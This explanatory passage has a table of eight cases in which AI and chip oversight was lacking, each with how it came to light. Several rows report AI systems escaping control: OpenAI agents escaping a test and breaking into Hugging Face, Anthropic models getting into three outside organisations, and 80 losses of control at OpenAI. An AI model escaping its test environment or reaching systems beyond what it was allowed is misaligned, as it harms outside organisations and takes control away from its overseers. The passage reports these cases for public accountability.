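Officials uncovered three of the eight cases below through their own checks or monitoring. They learned of the 80 incidents at OpenAI only after Hugging Face's discovery prompted an investigation. None of the eight is known to have started with an employee's tip or a confidential filing under a state safety law, although the public might not hear of it if one had. Like New York City's count of one problem in 32, the table can include only cases that somebody noticed.

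| Case | What was missing, wrong or in dispute | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Chip buyer Megaspeed, from 2024 | Suspected smuggling of Nvidia chips, which the company denies | The Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity |
| xAI's Grok 4, July 2025 | No model card, despite a promise to share test results | Anyone could see that it was missing |
| New York City hiring audits, December 2025 | 17 potential violations at 32 companies | State auditors rechecked the city's reviews |
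| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Whether OpenAI had skipped safeguards that its framework required | A watchdog group compared OpenAI's published documents |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test | The victim detected the intrusion |
| Anthropic's escaped models, July 2026 | Models had got into three outside organisations | Anthropic announced it |
| Training-data summaries, August 2026 | More than 30 companies had not published one | The EU's AI Office looked for them |
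| OpenAI's 80 losses of control, November 2026 | More than 50 had never been made public | OpenAI told California's attorney general during his investigation |
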